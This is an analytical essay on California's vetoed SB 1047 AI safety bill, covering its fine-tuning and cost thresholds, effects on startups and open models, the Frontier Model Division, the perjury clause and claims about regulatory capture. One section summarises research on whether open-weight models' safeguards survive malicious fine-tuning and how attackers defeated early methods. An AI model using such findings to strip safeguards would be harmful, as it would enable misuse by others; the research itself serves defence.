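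Suppose instead that a company spends $12 million fine-tuning the same model. The company would not have counted as a developer under the bill, and the original developer would have stayed responsible for the result, because the text required at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP in addition to the $10 million in spending. At the efficiency Meta achieved with Llama, that much computing takes about 24 million H100 hours, which would cost $49 million at $2 an hour and $97 million at $4, so $12 million buys a quarter of it at best. Most summaries of the bill wrongly make the fine-tuning company responsible. Rodriguez told her listeners so, and Labenz described $10 million as the point where responsibility passes to the fine-tuner.

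Labenz thought that even a $10 million threshold was too high, and possibly unfair to Meta, because hardly anyone spends that much on fine-tuning. At 2024 prices, the actual threshold was several times higher. Calvin had agreed in May that trivially removing a guardrail is different from building a new model with 10 or 50 percent of the original training cost. The bill's August text made that distinction, but it left the original developer responsible for some very expensive work by other companies.

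### Startups and the models they build on

Y Combinator sent Wiener a letter in June 2024 on behalf of more than a hundred AI startup founders. The founders argued that developers cannot predict every use of a model, that liability for misuse would discourage investment and research, and that the shutdown requirement could amount to a ban on open-source development. In August, Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* (2024) still reported their fear that the bill would stifle innovation.

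On the bill's direct burden, Calvin said that a company that spends $100 million training one model is no "mom-and-pop corner store" and can afford to test what it has built. This argument is convincing for the text he was defending in August. It would have been much weaker in May, when the bill had no cost floor and also covered models expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 FLOP. Labenz complained then that a developer might not know whether it fell under that clause. Calvin replied that a developer surprised by its model's ability would not be in trouble, so long as it added the safeguards once it found out. Ball said that everyone knew the bill would reach beyond large companies within five years, and under the May text it probably would have.

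The indirect burden on startups was harder to dismiss, and Calvin accepted it as a good-faith objection. Most startups build on models that others release instead of training large ones themselves, and Meta might release less if it had to worry about every modified copy of Llama. Calvin thought the damage would be limited to models that cost more than $100 million, that tests had shown to be capable of a catastrophe, and that nobody knew how to release safely. The act would clearly forbid release in those cases, but a cautious company might also withhold a model whose test results were unclear, and startups would lose access to that one too.

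Meta might have grown more cautious even without the bill. In July 2025, with no such law in force, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to open source as AI became more powerful. Ball had predicted in May 2024 that Meta's leaders would show this kind of restraint, and he took it as a reason not to legislate, but Calvin did not want public safety to depend on how Zuckerberg felt on a given day.

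### Leaving California and competing with China

Calvin did not take companies' threats to leave California seriously, because the bill would apply to anyone who did business there. He acknowledged that some companies had withheld products from Europe, but thought this was mostly because of privacy and antitrust rules. He said a company would leave only if compliance cost more than its California revenue, and that complying with this bill would cost far less.

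Ball suggested in August that Meta might instead write a license that excluded Californians, as he thought it might do for Europeans. Calvin answered that Meta has its headquarters in Menlo Park, so it would have to move the whole company as well as give up the California market. Ball immediately conceded that he had been "transparently wrong". The bill contains no clause on its geographical reach, and Calvin's reading rests on the ordinary rule that a company can be sued where it is based. Calvin admitted elsewhere that location might matter for whistleblower protections and for lawsuits brought before any harm had occurred, so a company would have gained something by moving, though it is hard to believe the gain would have justified the move.

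Calvin pointed out that some people who warned about losing the race to China also wanted to publish the most powerful American models, which Chinese companies could then download. He added that China regulates its own AI companies strictly, and that American developers were already doing most of what the bill required while staying ahead. The first point shows that some opponents were inconsistent, but it does not address the concern, which Ball shared, about California setting national security policy. Ball argued in May that the Chinese government would not care about a California exemption, and the bill indeed had no practical power over a laboratory in China.

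Calvin also doubted in May that China could compete at the frontier without access to open American models. That prediction has held up less well, since Chinese laboratories now lead in open-weight models and American companies use them widely. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

SB 1047 cannot have caused any of this, since Newsom vetoed it. The shift weakens the prediction that startups would fail without Llama, because they had other models to use. But it makes the competitive objection stronger than it looked in 2024. If the bill had led Meta to hold back its best models, more startups would presumably have turned to Chinese ones, whose developers California could hardly have audited.

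### The bet on expensive models

Calvin compared the threshold to a speed limit, which is arbitrary at the margin but lets drivers know what they have to do. He also called it a bet that dangerous models would be very expensive to make. If someone could make one for $10,000, he said, no state law would keep it from spreading. He expected algorithms to become more efficient by a single-digit multiple each year, and agreed that the bill would achieve little if the gain were suddenly 10,000-fold.

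Training costs fell quickly. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported in December 2024 that the final training run of its V3 model had taken about 2.8 million chip hours and cost $5.6 million, not counting earlier experiments. Meta had used eleven times as much chip time for Llama 3.1 405B, and V3 matched or beat that model on most of the tests DeepSeek published. In August 2025 OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, that had taken 2.1 million H100 hours to train. Even at $4 an hour, that comes to less than a tenth of the bill's cost floor.

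Comparing two companies' models exaggerates the progress in algorithms, because Meta had chosen a simple and costly design. A cheap model can also do well on tests without being dangerous. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it to be as harmful as possible in biology and hacking, and judged that it still fell short of the company's "high" risk level. SB 1047 would have required this kind of test for the models it covered, but OpenAI ran it voluntarily on gpt-oss, which the bill would have exempted.

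The bet looks better if dangerous abilities appear first in expensive models, which seems likely. The strongest models still come from companies with enormous training budgets, and open models have followed some months behind. The bill would have required tests of the expensive model, giving governments and infrastructure operators some warning before a cheap equivalent arrived, but it would have done little about the cheap one. A company can also train a small model on a large one's answers, a method known as distillation. The bill would not have treated that small model as a derivative, because its definition covered only copies of the original.

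Calvin's argument about the $10,000 model explains why the law should ignore hobbyists, but not why the threshold should be $100 million rather than $10 million. A laboratory that spends $20 million on a training run is an identifiable company with lawyers and an office, so a state can regulate it. The higher threshold protected startups, which was a reasonable political choice, but by 2025 it also excluded some of the most capable open models in the world.

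### Safeguards that survive fine-tuning

Much of the conflict would disappear if developers could build safeguards that downstream users could not remove. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, co-wrote a paper on such methods in 2024, and everyone on the August podcast hoped the methods would work. Ball said they could nearly solve the problem, although the treated models seemed slightly less capable. Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur who also took part, thought progress on them would be the best thing the bill could produce. Calvin expected the bill to give companies a reason to pay for the research.

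That December, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that modest changes to the attacker's fine-tuning could defeat the early methods. In 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues had more success with a different approach. For *Deep Ignorance*, they removed texts relevant to biological weapons from the data before training, so the models never learned the material. These small models, with 6.9 billion parameters, resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of such text and showed no measurable loss of other abilities. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

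This partly meets the exception Calvin allowed for in May 2024. A developer that filtered its data carefully would have a much stronger claim to have taken reasonable care over biological weapons, even after publishing the weights. Cyberattacks are harder to address this way, because finding flaws in software takes largely the same knowledge as writing it, and few developers would want to remove that knowledge.

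## Were critics right about a new regulator, prison and regulatory capture?

Opponents also warned that California was building a powerful AI regulator and that founders could go to prison, and some said the leading laboratories had arranged the bill to shut out rivals. Calvin rejected all of these claims, and by August he was complaining that people who should have known better kept repeating falsehoods. He was right about prison and about who wrote the bill, but less accurate about the regulator.

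### The Frontier Model Division

Until August 2024, the bill would have created a Frontier Model Division, at first inside California's Department of Technology and, after the June amendments, directly under the Government Operations Agency. On The Cognitive Revolution in May, Dean Ball objected to a centralized AI regulator. Calvin replied that the Division would do little more than receive companies' certifications. It could not grant licenses or make rules, and the Attorney General would do most of the enforcement. He said he too doubted whether a central regulator would know enough to do the job.

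Ball answered that a recent amendment let the Division change the computing threshold. He expected the Division to keep lowering it, because developers are always learning to train models with less computing. He also pointed out that fees and fines from AI companies would pay for the Division, much as the nuclear industry pays for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. He thought this funding invited the companies to capture their regulator and would make the Division hard to shrink if a later legislature worried less about AI.

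The bill's text mostly supports Calvin on thresholds. The California Legislature printed its 5 June amendments alongside the 16 May wording they replaced. Under the May wording, the Division would issue guidance on "technical thresholds and benchmarks" to help developers determine whether the bill covered their models. It could not change the 10^26 FLOP figure. But the May definition also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with that much computing, and the Division's guidance could have mattered a good deal for those models.

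Calvin understated the rest of the Division's role. Before training a covered model that had not earned an exemption, a developer would have had to "implement all covered guidance", including the Division's guidance on safety risks. The developer's safety protocol would also have had to meet any further criteria the Division set. Because developers would have had to follow its guidance, the Division would have had something close to rule-making power. The Division would also have advised the Attorney General on possible violations and drafted jury instructions for trials under the act.

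Ball was mostly wrong about the Division's funding. An early version of the bill, the California Legislature's *SB 1047*, already barred the Division from spending its fees until the legislature appropriated them, and the June amendments capped the fees at the reasonable cost of running the office. Only a court could impose penalties, and the bill limited their size, so Ball was also wrong that the Division could set fines as high as it liked. He had a better point about political pressure, since legislators have less reason to cut an office that costs taxpayers nothing.

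Then the bill moved toward what Ball had described. In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed letting the Division update the definition of a covered model from 2027, and the amendments of 20 June gave it that power over the FLOP threshold. Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, had tentatively supported the bill but nearly changed his mind around this time because he thought the board overseeing the Division had too much power. In August Calvin recalled the Division's role as issuing only guidance, never mandatory rules, which was wrong for that summer's text. The Division could not change the $100 million cost floor, so it could have extended the bill to expensive models trained with less computing, but not to models below that cost.

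### What the Government Operations Agency inherited

Wiener dropped the Division in August, partly because Anthropic doubted that California could find the money and technical talent for a new regulator. Calvin told 80,000 Hours that there were "some fair points there". The other reason was the state's deficit, which Ball had suggested in May that California deal with before creating such an office.

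Under the final bill, companies would send their compliance statements and incident reports to the Attorney General. The existing Government Operations Agency would take over rule-making. By January 2027, it would have to issue regulations on auditing and on the computing thresholds for covered models, along with guidance on preventing critical harm. The Board of Frontier Models would have to approve all of this, as the legal blog Inside Global Tech explained. The board had grown from five members to nine, although Labenz told his listeners it was gone. The Governor would appoint five members, including one from the AI industry and one from the open-source community, and legislative leaders would appoint the other four. No member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated.

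So the final bill kept some rule-making power and a board. The bigger change was that the California Legislature's final text required developers only to "consider" the state's guidance, along with federal guidance and industry practice, whereas the June text had required them to implement the state's guidance.

Ball said in August on The Cognitive Revolution that the revisions had considerably reduced his fears about the state office. But he thought the Agency was a strange choice. It handles things like personnel and computer systems for the rest of the state government, and he compared it to the federal General Services Administration. He also worried about "soft law", official guidance that is not legally binding but that companies ignore at some risk. His example was Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who had praised open models and implied that the commission would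 frown on companies that stopped releasing them. If Meta decided its next model was too dangerous to publish, it might fear trouble with the commission for keeping the model closed.

Calvin's own account of the bill gives this worry some support. He expected the Agency's guidelines to help define what "reasonable care" meant for a developer. So although a company could legally have considered the guidance and rejected it, a court might well have held that decision against it after a disaster.

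Ball thought the new arrangement could fail in two ways. Groups with something to lose from AI, such as hospitals, lawyers, teachers and the state's own employees, might get the rules expanded to protect themselves. Or the Agency might put out long, empty memos, and companies would tick the boxes and stop thinking about safety. Calvin had raised much the same concern as the second one in May, before the bill required outside audits, when he said companies would probably hire a firm like Deloitte to go through a checklist. The final bill required yearly audits, and Calvin said the state's audit rules would stop auditors from competing to be lenient. That is a sensible purpose, but achieving it depends on good rules from an agency with little experience of AI.

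### Jail for failing to foresee misuse

In June 2024 Y Combinator told Wiener that the bill's perjury clause meant AI developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software." Other critics went further, including one quoted by Brookings who thought the Division would have police powers to jail developers for "the thoughtcrime of doing AI research."

The spring text, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), did require a developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury. A developer that claimed an exemption had to certify its reasons in the same way.

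Wiener replied on 1 July with an open letter, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024). He called the jail claim a scare tactic. He wrote that perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath and that "Good faith mistakes are not perjury." Calvin made the same argument to 80,000 Hours in August. He added that the perjury clause had by then been removed from the bill and that the bill applied only to models costing more than $100 million.

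They were right about the law. As Brookings explained, a California prosecutor has to prove that the defendant willfully stated something they knew to be false, and convictions are rare. Under the June text, a developer that wrongly claimed an exemption in good faith also stayed in compliance if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped using the model until it met the other requirements. Y Combinator's claim was therefore false when the firm made it.

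Andreessen Horowitz had been more careful, writing that the bill would impose civil "and in some cases criminal liability" on developers. Wiener called this misleading, partly because it suggested that the bill covered startups. But the firm was correct about criminal liability, because the bill expanded the crime of perjury, according to the legislature's summary of the 5 June text.

Critics could also argue that the threat of prosecution would deter honest people. Brookings mentioned warnings that an ambitious prosecutor might abuse the clause. That is easier to imagine because the certificate had to include the officer's assessment of how dangerous the model might be and how likely the safety protocol was to fail. Engineers disagree about such things, often in writing. An officer who signed an optimistic assessment after reading a colleague's pessimistic memo would have committed no crime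 if they believed what they signed, but they might still have worried about having to explain the memo to a jury. Some would have hired more lawyers or delayed a release.

That would have been a real drawback, though only for a few senior executives at very large companies. The clause was also meant to make executives somewhat nervous, so that they would take the certificate seriously. Brookings thought removing it might make little practical difference, since prosecutors rarely win perjury cases and lying to the government still carried civil liability.

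### Did the leading laboratories write the bill?

By May, people online were saying that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had secretly written SB 1047 to keep newcomers out. Calvin called this completely false. He said the companies "did not write this bill" and that the idea was Wiener's own. The sponsors and Wiener's office had talked to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which had varied views and wanted changes. Trade associations whose members included Google, Meta and Microsoft already publicly opposed the bill.

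In August OpenAI came out against it too. Calvin said he had not seen anyone who had blamed OpenAI admit to being wrong. His irritation is understandable, because a company that had secretly written a bill to protect itself would be unlikely to lobby against it just before the final vote. Anthropic did influence the text, but openly and late, and it mostly asked for a weaker bill.

Ball told Calvin in May that the big companies had not written the bill and that regulatory capture was not its aim. But he said capture was very likely to be its effect, and that people should judge a law by its effects. He thought the bill would help OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at the expense of Meta, whose strategy depended on open models, and of most startups and many academics.

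This is a much better argument, and Calvin's denial does not answer it. The bill did fall harder on open developers. But if it had been as useful to the closed laboratories as Ball expected, it is odd that OpenAI fought it and that Google, by Calvin's account, quietly did the same. Ball argued in August that OpenAI mainly thought California was the wrong government for the job. If so, OpenAI did not value the advantage over Meta enough to accept a state law. The June cost floor further weakened Ball's argument by removing the direct burden on small companies, though the risk remained that large ones would release less.

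### Li, Pelosi and the shutdown clause

Fei-Fei Li's letter against the bill carried particular weight because Nancy Pelosi cited it. Calvin called Pelosi's opposition "a little bit painful" because he admired her. He said Li's warning in the letter that the shutdown requirement would destroy open-source AI "just is false".

Brookings was less sure that this was a misrepresentation. It found that earlier versions had clearly limited the duty to models under the developer's control, but that the 20 June amendment omitted this limit for the original model. Eleven days later, Wiener wrote that the amendment had made the exemption for open models "crystal clear". If Brookings is right, the amendment made the exemption less clear.

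Li published her letter while the bill contained that wording, and the August amendments then restored the limit. By the time Calvin called her statement false on 19 August, it was false about the amended bill. It was a defensible reading of the version she had criticized, though probably not the one a court would have chosen.

Li made a weaker argument when she wrote that "budding coders and entrepreneurs" would suffer because they would have to predict every possible use of their models. By then the bill put no duties on anyone training a model for less than $100 million. Pelosi's mistake does little to weaken her position, because her other objections did not depend on how the shutdown clause worked.

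### Errors on both sides

Brookings listed four important misrepresentations by opponents: that developers had to prove their models safe, that honest mistakes could count as perjury, that the shutdown requirement applied to open models (a doubtful inclusion), and that the bill directly covered startups and academics. Researchers at Caltech had protested that proving a model safe was "virtually impossible", but the bill required only reasonable assurance. Brookings thought this misunderstanding probably helped get that standard removed from the bill.

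Y Combinator also suggested that the bill might apply to Google's search algorithm. Wiener answered that SB 1047 did not use the term "frontier model", even though the bill created a Frontier Model Division. But he was right that the thresholds ruled out ordinary software.

Supporters made some errors that Brookings did not list. In the same letter, which asked two firms to respect the facts, Wiener wrote that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer neglected its duties and a catastrophe followed. That was not true of the July bill, which still let the state sue over careless practices before any harm. The letter also confirms a phrase Ball had recalled from memory, in which Wiener called the bill's liability "profoundly smaller and more narrow than existing law".

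Ball said in August that there had been inaccuracies on both sides, and he had made a few himself. Besides the point about fines, he had said in May that cybercrime caused about $9 trillion in damage in 2023. Labenz objected that this would be nearly a tenth of the world economy, and said he had seen people on the safety side use the same number.

Calvin's complaint is fair about the jail claim and the secret-authorship story, which were untrue from the start. It is less fair to people who criticized earlier versions of the bill. Critics who objected before 5 June to the lack of a cost floor, or before August to a new state office, described the bill correctly, and Wiener changed it partly because of them. The claims that an agency would stretch its powers and that companies would become too cautious were predictions. They can't be called false, and the veto prevented them from being tested.

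Calvin credited the useful critics, smart people on the internet who he said had tested the bill in real time and noticed problems its drafters had missed. He singled out Charles Foster, who seemed to know every part of the text, and said some amendments closely matched suggestions from the online AI community. One of the biggest of these was the cost floor. The experience made him more optimistic about long, open legislative processes.

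Y Combinator and a16z also had the chance to propose changes. Wiener wrote that Y Combinator was among the first groups he approached in 2023, but that neither firm had sent him a detailed proposal for improving the bill by July 2024. Ball, who published his first criticism the day after the bill's text appeared, also thought the debate was healthier than most policy fights he had known.

### Opposing the first step

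Calvin did not think the bill's details explained how angry its opponents were. He told 80,000 Hours that many of them saw it as a first step toward shutting down AI development, or expected other states to copy it. He said they had concluded that "we need to really slam the door shut on model-level regulation".

Good evidence supports this reading. A post on a16z's website had called for no liability at the model level, and opposition grew while the bill became milder. Even Ball, who accepted that some regulation of models would eventually be necessary, said taking the first step was like being "a little bit pregnant". However small the bill was, it would end the tradition of letting anyone release software without permission or much fear of a lawsuit.

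But people can oppose a bill in good faith because of where it leads. Calvin himself said in August that SB 1047 took a step on whether to regulate models during development and on whether states should have a role. Someone who thought those steps were mistakes had a reason to oppose even a modest version. The motive Calvin described explains why amendments did not win these opponents over, but it does not excuse the claim about jail.

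The later campaign against state AI laws also fits his reading. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years, and a16z supported federal preemption. The Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove the moratorium from a budget bill. In December President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The moratorium would have covered much more than rules on models, so by then at least some of the industry's allies wanted more than Calvin had suspected. Other supporters wanted one national standard, which Calvin had also said he would prefer, but the moratorium would have blocked state rules without replacing them with a federal one.
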